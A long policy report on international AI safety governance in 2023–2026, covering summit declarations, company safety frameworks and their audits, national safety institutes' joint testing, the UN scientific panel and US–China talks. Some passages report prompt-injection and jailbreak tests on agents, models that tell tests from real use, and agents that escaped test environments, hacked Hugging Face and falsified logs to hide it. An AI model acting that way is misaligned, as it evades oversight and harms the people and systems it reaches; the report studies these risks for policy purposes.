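India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which emphasised development and wider access to AI. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations called for "safe, robust and trustworthy" AI, according to Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*. The United States signed this time, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit the day before the declaration came out that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration was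 not binding. Several leading developers also promised to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages.

| Meeting | Countries that signed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | Refused | Signed |
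| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 | Signed | Signed |

The number of signatories tripled in just over two years, but the later declarations contained much less about dangerous models. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since a text with fewer demands is easier to sign. The wider attendance did bring in countries that will use AI without building it and have their own reasons to care about access and languages.

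Switzerland announced in New Delhi that it would host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Japan wants to hold one too, and Macron told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in April that he supported the idea.

### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

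The summit was not responsible for all 12. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before the Seoul meeting, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The start-up Magic published its policy in July 2024, apparently before it signed. The other 16 companies signed without a framework, and eight of them later produced one.

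The deadline seems to have made a difference to these eight, because six of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, although xAI's framework was only a draft. Six companies acting independently are unlikely to have picked the same month. Some may have planned to publish eventually, in which case the summit only made them publish sooner. The large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and had published no framework by late 2025, but two companies are too few for a useful comparison.

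Some of what companies published also fell short of what the commitments asked for. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept their commitments, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

The most detailed audit, from the French non-profit SaferAI, is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four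 equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, averaged from 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas. The median company scored 18%.

A second audit covers what companies do as well as what they promise in their frameworks. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to early June 2026.

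| Company | First framework | Score for the framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | C |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% | Not graded |
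| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 16% | F |
| NVIDIA | 2025 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | July 2024 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 2024 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None by mid-2026 | – | D− |
| Mistral AI | No full framework by mid-2026 | – | F |

Neither set of scores is very reliable. Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that no AI company could be expected to meet yet, although a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would already score 54%. They can judge only what companies write down, not whether they follow it. xAI, for example, had promised to share its evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while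 SaferAI gave them almost equal scores. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

Still, both audits rank Anthropic and OpenAI first, though neither gives even these two a good rating. The companies had agreed to define how much risk they would accept, but all 12 frameworks scored below 25% on this, and they often relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. xAI's draft framework did contain specific thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of its hacking ability, and the final framework, published a month after the model, omitted them.

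The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also diluted or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

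That condition is to be expected in a collaboration problem, and a conditional pledge may even be more believable than an unconditional one that the company would abandon under pressure. But someone has to bring about the condition, and the summits cannot verify that several companies have stopped.

Legislators may get more out of the frameworks than the summits did. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give regulators a framework, so Mistral, a signatory, may have one that the public can't see. Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to keep those rules vague, so regulators would have to set some minimum content, as the EU code does.

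### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked Bengio to lead a report on what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC's climate assessments, although it is far smaller and much faster to produce.

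About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Nearly 100 specialists contributed, and Britain's AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat. The report summarises published research and does not recommend policies. The 2026 edition warned that testing models before release had become harder because some can distinguish tests from real use. A shared account of the evidence could make governments more cautious even when they disagree about regulation.

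There is little direct evidence that the report has changed any government's decision. IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* says that policymakers already valued the interim version as an authoritative source, but that does not show they acted on it. The United States did not back the second edition. A UN scientific panel now does overlapping work, and governments will have to decide whether they need both.

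The report has continued through three changes of host, while most of the summits' other priorities changed with the venue. Having a chair, a small staff and a publication date probably helped.

### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

Macron's November 2026 meeting took place outside the main summit series. It followed talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). About 50 people took part, most of them by video, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The French presidency described the resulting declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models. This overstates the declaration's novelty, since 16 companies had already made more precise promises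 in Seoul.

Accounts differ on who signed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch list also has nine companies. Stanciuc adds Sakana AI and notes that Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

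The declaration commits developers and governments more firmly to some measures than to others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down. They only "acknowledge" the danger that people could strip the safeguards from models anyone can download, and "recognize the importance" of close internal monitoring. Governments commit to give whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation, but they recognize a "need" to clarify the law on who pays when an AI system does large-scale damage across borders.

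The clause on independent evaluation could let developers carry on as before, but the signatories also agree to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. That commitment could matter a good deal in a country with demanding standards, but it adds nothing where there are none.

The signatories commit to sharing information about incidents and call rapid alert systems essential, but the text leaves open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. It also does not specify which events a company must report, to whom, or how quickly. The nuclear convention on early notification specifies all three.

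Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call also sets no level of risk at which a developer should switch a model off, though it requires a way to do so. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, which CeSIA also complained about. Takaichi said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, so the promised common framework may be fairly loose.

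Anthropic and OpenAI already disclose more than most of their competitors, so their signatures are weak evidence of any change. Mistral is a better test. It signed in Seoul, had published no full framework two years later and came last in the Future of Life Institute's ratings. If Mistral now discloses the risks of its models and lets outsiders test the models, it will be plausible that the Paris Call changed something, although EU law pushes in the same direction.

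Macron has proposed giving the declaration more force by making agreement to its principles a condition for access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. France could not do this alone, because the EU sets most rules on what companies may sell in its single market, and dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list of participants. Banning Google's and Meta's models would also be expensive for the many European firms that use them.

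More fundamentally, a company can agree to principles while changing almost nothing it does. If Europe admitted any developer that signed, every developer would sign, and a signature would no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Market access would change behaviour only if it depended on a requirement that a company could fail, such as passing an independent test or reporting incidents by a deadline. The Paris Call defines neither, though the common evaluation framework could eventually provide the test.

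### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers had planned no negotiated text, and UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said beforehand that the proposed risk framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics. It would help countries build their own safety systems in compatible ways. In his opening speech, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These requests mostly concern coordination, so a framework could be useful without any power to punish.

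Many governments would first need skilled staff. High-income countries have about 500 computer incident response teams, and low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the hosts used their closing call to action to ask governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, and that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. No one has yet provided the money. Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a capacity fund, but the call to action names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

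Mottley argued that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off a system it has bought. She wanted the off switch to be a condition of purchase. Earlier summits had mostly avoided both issues. A country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power with a large developer, but a group of governments that insisted on the same contract clause might get it.

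Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had made any commitment in Bridgetown. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, before the framework's deadline in late 2027. He has said he will recommend that his successor give particular attention to the control of AI, but the successor can set other priorities.

### The case for summits, and how to improve them

Summits can produce agreements quickly. The Paris Call took less than five months from the discussions in Évian to signature, while the IAEA needs at least 28 months to produce a safety guide. Summits also include the AI companies, which own the models and know the most about them. No single government can block the result. When the United States refused to sign in 2025, the other countries went ahead without it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention cannot do this because their rules require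 consensus.

The drawback of this freedom is that each host can start again with a different subject. The series moved from safety at Bletchley Park to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Macron and Guterres then held separate safety meetings within two weeks, and both asked for comparable evaluations and better incident reporting. A developer could reasonably wait to see which initiatives last before spending money on any of them.

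No one tracks earlier promises on the summits' behalf. Non-profits have done most of the checking on the Seoul commitments, without any right to see companies' private information. Civil society groups have had little influence on the summit texts. Before the Bletchley Park meeting, more than 100 organisations and experts complained that it had shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI. Later summits invited far more civil society groups, but governments still negotiated the declarations. Some of these groups signed the Paris Call, but the text was already finished.

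One remedy is a small permanent secretariat that would keep a public list of every promise, who made it and when it is due. An existing organisation could do this, such as the OECD, which already collects reports from companies under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. But China does not belong to the OECD, and its companies might prefer to report to someone else. A cheaper option is to copy the G20, which also has no permanent secretariat but has the previous, current and next hosts plan together. Each summit could also open with an independent review of the last one's promises, and civil society groups could help choose the reviewers. A separate safety track would keep safety on the agenda while letting the host pick the other themes.

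Closer tracking could make companies more cautious about what they sign. A firm that expects an auditor to check a promise will ask for weaker wording, and some firms will decline to take part. Tracking may still be worthwhile if companies intend to keep the promises that remain.

Some improvement is possible even without new staff. The Seoul commitments had a measurable effect on publication because signatories promised a particular document by a particular date, so anyone could see who had failed to deliver. The signatories of the Paris Call could likewise agree to put their first evaluation findings in the shared repository before the Geneva summit.

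## National AI safety institutes and their joint testing

Early versions of national taskforces that feed into a summit already exist. Roughly a dozen governments have created bodies that test AI models or organise research on their risks, and the Network has ten members. Their work has led companies to fix specific faults and has shown that competent teams can easily get different scores for the same model. But their first shared guidance dates only from July 2026, and no summit declaration has visibly adopted any of their methods.

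### From a British taskforce to a dozen institutes

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November, the government turned this Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than bias or free speech.

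The institute's funding has kept growing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same budget set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes a series of actions on its own.

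Other governments created similar bodies, though most of them are much smaller.

| Body | Start | Where it sits | Resources announced | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Science ministry | £100 million at first, £120 million more in 2026 | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Up to $10 million in 2024 | None |
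| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Government IT agency | About 30 staff in 2025 | None |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information, test models and impose fines |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the research centre that became the institute | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | None |
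| Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | State research institute | About 30 staff planned | None |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Group of universities and research bodies | Part of a national AI programme | None |
| France's INESIA | 2025 | Group of existing state bodies | No separate budget announced | None |

The Biden administration placed the American safety institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards and is not a regulator. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its purpose. The center still tests models for dangerous abilities, but it also evaluates foreign rivals' models and opposes foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

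Only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to have a track record.

China has no single government AI safety institute. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and state-backed research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to such institutes. The association coordinates research and speaks for Chinese experts abroad, but it has no authority over companies. Chinese regulators do, and they require companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before launch.

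### Access by agreement

Outside the EU, the institutes usually see unreleased models only because companies let them. The companies at Bletchley Park had promised such access, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading ones had still not given it to the British institute. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

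Some of this testing changed the products. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute also sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI might have found some of these problems itself, but probably not all of them before an outsider did.

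A company has good reason to accept this kind of help. It gets free work from skilled testers, some of whom know classified information about weapons, and a fault that takes a day to fix barely disrupts its plans. It would have much less reason to accept a finding that called for a six-month delay. The institute could not block the release, and the company could give it less time with the next model or end the agreement. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill therefore has a reason to criticise gently, as does an agency funded by the states it inspects.

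### How the Network works

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some, such as Australia, had no institute yet and sent another government office. India and China are not members.

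The United States was the Network's first chair. Britain became coordinator in December 2025, when the members met in San Diego and dropped "AI safety" from its name (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Between summits, the members meet alongside academic conferences, compare their methods and run joint tests.

### A mathematics test with three different scores

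The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, on public benchmarks. One contained school mathematics problems, and another asked questions about short texts, including some that the texts did not answer. Models at the time already did well on both, but the institutes wanted to compare their testing methods.

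| Institute | Mathematics, first result (%) | Mathematics, after fixing the code (%) | Reading test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three teams gave the model eight worked examples before each mathematics problem, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their first results still differed by 6.5 percentage points. After sharing code and transcripts, the teams traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracted its final answers, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Correcting these problems cut the model's error rate in Singapore's test from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than three-fifths of its apparent mistakes there came from the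 test.

The reading scores differed because the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions it gave the model. None of the three scores was wrong, because each measured the model under different conditions. But if an agreement required developers to delay any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, differences like these would lead the United States to delay a model that Britain and Singapore let through.

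American staff also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the staff had given it examples only in English, which may have exaggerated the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise examined whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The questions covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

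Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States does not appear among the participants. The participating institutes together translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated some of them independently. At each participating institute, people who knew the language judged the answers.

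On average, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

The institutes also had another AI model judge the answers, because human review is slow. This AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had begun with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

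The right answer can also depend on where the user lives, which was a problem for human reviewers. Canadian staff judged the Cantonese answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, so the model had no reason to refuse. An international test can use the same questions and scoring method everywhere, but on some subjects it needs different correct answers for different countries.

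### Testing agents

Nine members took part in the third exercise. The United States again did not, although the nine used some American testing code. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that they published the results for a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call the exercise the Network's largest so far.

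Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but led the agent to a web page or file containing hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. On average, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%.

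These low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not carry one out. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A high pass rate could also mislead. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canadian reviewers suspected that the models were too weak in Farsi to follow them. If so, the models would become less safe as their Farsi improved.

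Britain led the other part, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU teams gave two downloadable models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. When the testers made the models' output more random, one model got worse and the other hardly changed.

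Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An automatic search found signs of technical trouble in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Stronger models might have found a way around these problems. Still, a government relying on such scores could underestimate a model's hacking ability. Seah and colleagues recommend checking beforehand that every task is solvable, choosing each model's settings with a quick trial, and setting the text limit high enough that raising it further would not help.

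### The first shared guidance

In February 2026 the members published eight points on which they agreed, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting how uncertain its results are. The Network, which abbreviates its new name to NAAIMES, published the first detailed guidance in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers on choosing existing benchmarks, running them on AI models and keeping records that let others check the result.

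NAAIMES gives its most precise advice on how to find instructions that bring out a model's full ability. A tester who tries many versions of the instructions on the same questions will end up with one that suits those particular questions, and the score will be too high. NAAIMES therefore recommends three separate groups of questions. With 100 questions, a tester might use 3 to explore how the model behaves, 72 to improve the instructions, and 25 only for the final score.

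This makes the score fairer but less precise. A model that can answer 80% of such questions would usually score between 64% and 96% on a sample of 25, compared with 72% to 88% on all 100. NAAIMES treats the proportions as a rule of thumb, and testers with thousands of questions can hold back a larger share.

The guidance also addresses the differences found in the first joint test. Testers should always score models the same way, but they may give each model different instructions to find out the most it can do. They should record the settings, keep full transcripts and compare an AI judge's decisions with those of people.

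The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade automatically. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a task. It also doesn't explain how to interpret the results, so a government can't use it to decide which score should cause concern. The members plan further guidance, especially on agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

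There is little public evidence yet of who uses the July guidance. The members would probably have followed much of it anyway, because it draws heavily on existing documents from NIST and the British institute. The guidance could matter more to new testing firms, or to governments that could not have written their own.

### From the institutes to the summits

The Network's guidance adopted the British institute's previously published advice to divide questions into three groups. This method cannot be traced as far as the summits. The Paris Call asks for common evaluation tools but names no particular test or method.

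The Network's second joint test found weaker safeguards outside English. Testing in different languages was also one of the eight points its members agreed on shortly before the New Delhi summit, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. At the summit, developers promised to test in more languages. The Network may have influenced that promise, but India had its own reasons to ask for it, and companies want customers who don't speak English. The summits' influence on the Network is much clearer, since the Seoul summit led to its creation.

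The Network could contribute more through the Paris Call, whose signatories want its help in making test methods and results available to countries in different regions. They also promised a public repository, though the text does not specify who will run it. The repository could include benchmarking tools, risk assessments and methods for attacking a model's safeguards.

The Network isn't quite ready for this work. The standardised format promised in Paris requires a reporting template, but in February the Network's members had not agreed on how flexible such templates should be. The Paris Call gives priority to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and the July guidance does not cover many of the tests for these risks. The Canadian institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help an attacker or let developers train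 their models on the questions.

Membership is another difficulty. Of the nine governments on the Dutch government's original list of signatories, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan belong to the Network in their own right. Finland and the Netherlands take part through the EU. The other six Network members, including the United States, were not on that list, so the signatories cannot direct the Network on their own.

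### Skilled testers with diverging aims

The institutes' main strength is staff who can run a difficult test and notice when it has gone wrong. Repeating a test in another country also checks the institutes themselves, somewhat like peer review in nuclear safety. Without the American and British results, Singapore might not have discovered the fault in its mathematics test.

Few countries can do this work. The Network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call, but it would be wasteful for a country of its size to build a testing laboratory as large as Britain's. It could more easily use results from elsewhere, if it trusted the testers and they had tested in the languages its people speak. Even members with institutes have to choose what to leave out, and the July guidance does not set priorities for testers with little money. France's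 institute suggests starting with quick tests and going deeper only if the results could change a decision.

The members also want different things from testing. Britain now emphasises security, and the United States wants to help its companies sell abroad. They can still agree on how to count correct answers because this is a coordination problem. Limiting joint work to measurement has probably helped keep the United States involved. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presented the eight points on an American government website, although Trump rejects global regulation of AI.

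Deciding which result should stop a release is a collaboration problem and would be much harder. The institutes have avoided this question in their joint tests, most of which used models that were already publicly available. The EU's AI Office is the only member that could act on a bad result, by restricting a model's sale in Europe. A British finding about an unreleased American model might therefore have its greatest effect in Brussels, if the developer allowed the British institute to share it.

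## United Nations talks and the US–China incident channel

Besides the summits, the two main forums where governments discussed AI risks in 2026 were the United Nations and direct talks between the United States and China. All 193 UN member states can take part in the UN talks, which have so far led to scientific advice and debate, but nobody there can make the United States or China do anything. The US–China talks exclude every other country but include the two governments with the most influence over the leading developers. The two countries have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but by early December they had not said publicly who would send the warnings or what would count as an incident.

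### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people answered an open call for members. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years as individuals rather than government representatives, and no more than two can come from the same country.

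The panel must publish a report every year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It reviews existing research and may describe policies but not recommend them. Military AI is outside its remit, and it has no right to see a company's models or records.

Unlike the IPCC, the panel does not need governments to approve its summary line by line. It can therefore report every year, and no government can delete a chart it dislikes. But governments can disown its findings more easily, and the United States, which voted against the panel's membership, has accepted none of them. The panel is also small for its task. Its 40 members cover subjects ranging from jobs to loss of control of AI, while the IPCC had almost six times as many authors for its last report on the physical climate alone.

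The panel issued its first report days before a round of UN meetings in Geneva in July. It warned that governments may get the evidence they need to regulate AI too late to use it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The panel has the same problem, because it can only assess what others have already studied.

The panel published its brief on AI agents faster, in September. It described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months is quick for an international body, but too slow to help stop an attack in progress.

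### Geneva and the Security Council

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July. The General Assembly had designed it as a discussion for the co-chairs to summarize, so governments negotiated no commitments. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, said that week that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker reports that another UN official said the current political climate effectively ruled out binding global rules. The next Dialogue is due in 2027.

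More practical work took place at a UN technology summit in Geneva the same week. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, had adopted a standard for benchmarking AI models in March 2025. The standard's backers, led by the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, now want to build a shared international testing system on it. China does not belong to the Network of AI safety institutes, so the world could end up with two sets of test methods. Agreeing on a single set is a coordination problem, but each group would prefer that the other adapt.

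Another ITU group, backed by Huawei, Thales and the French and South Korean governments, is studying how to verify the identity of AI agents. A working method would help a government find out whose agent had entered its systems. But a badly behaved agent might still disguise itself. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

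On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene ministers for the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which would make AI a matter for the Council. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

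China has said since 2023 that it supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN. It risks little by saying so while the United States refuses, so the statement is weak evidence of whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Either country could also veto any Security Council order.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap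 for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

The new dialogue is part of the trade talks. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both, and they held the first AI session during trade consultations between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement gives the dialogue two senior leaders who meet often, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt discussions about accidents.

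Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed. The passages on AI are nearly the same. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another session in November ("by November" in the American version), and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The main difference between the American and Chinese texts is the name of the technology. The White House text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use this term. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers only to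 AI. The difference could matter if American officials later took "SI incidents" to mean only accidents with the most advanced models, because that would exclude serious accidents with older models, such as one that shut down a hospital.

### Shenzhen

Bessent said in early November he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This would have been a first step towards shared guidance.

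Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better communication and coordination to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On the same trip, Trump made his statement against "globalist regulation" of AI. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

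The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

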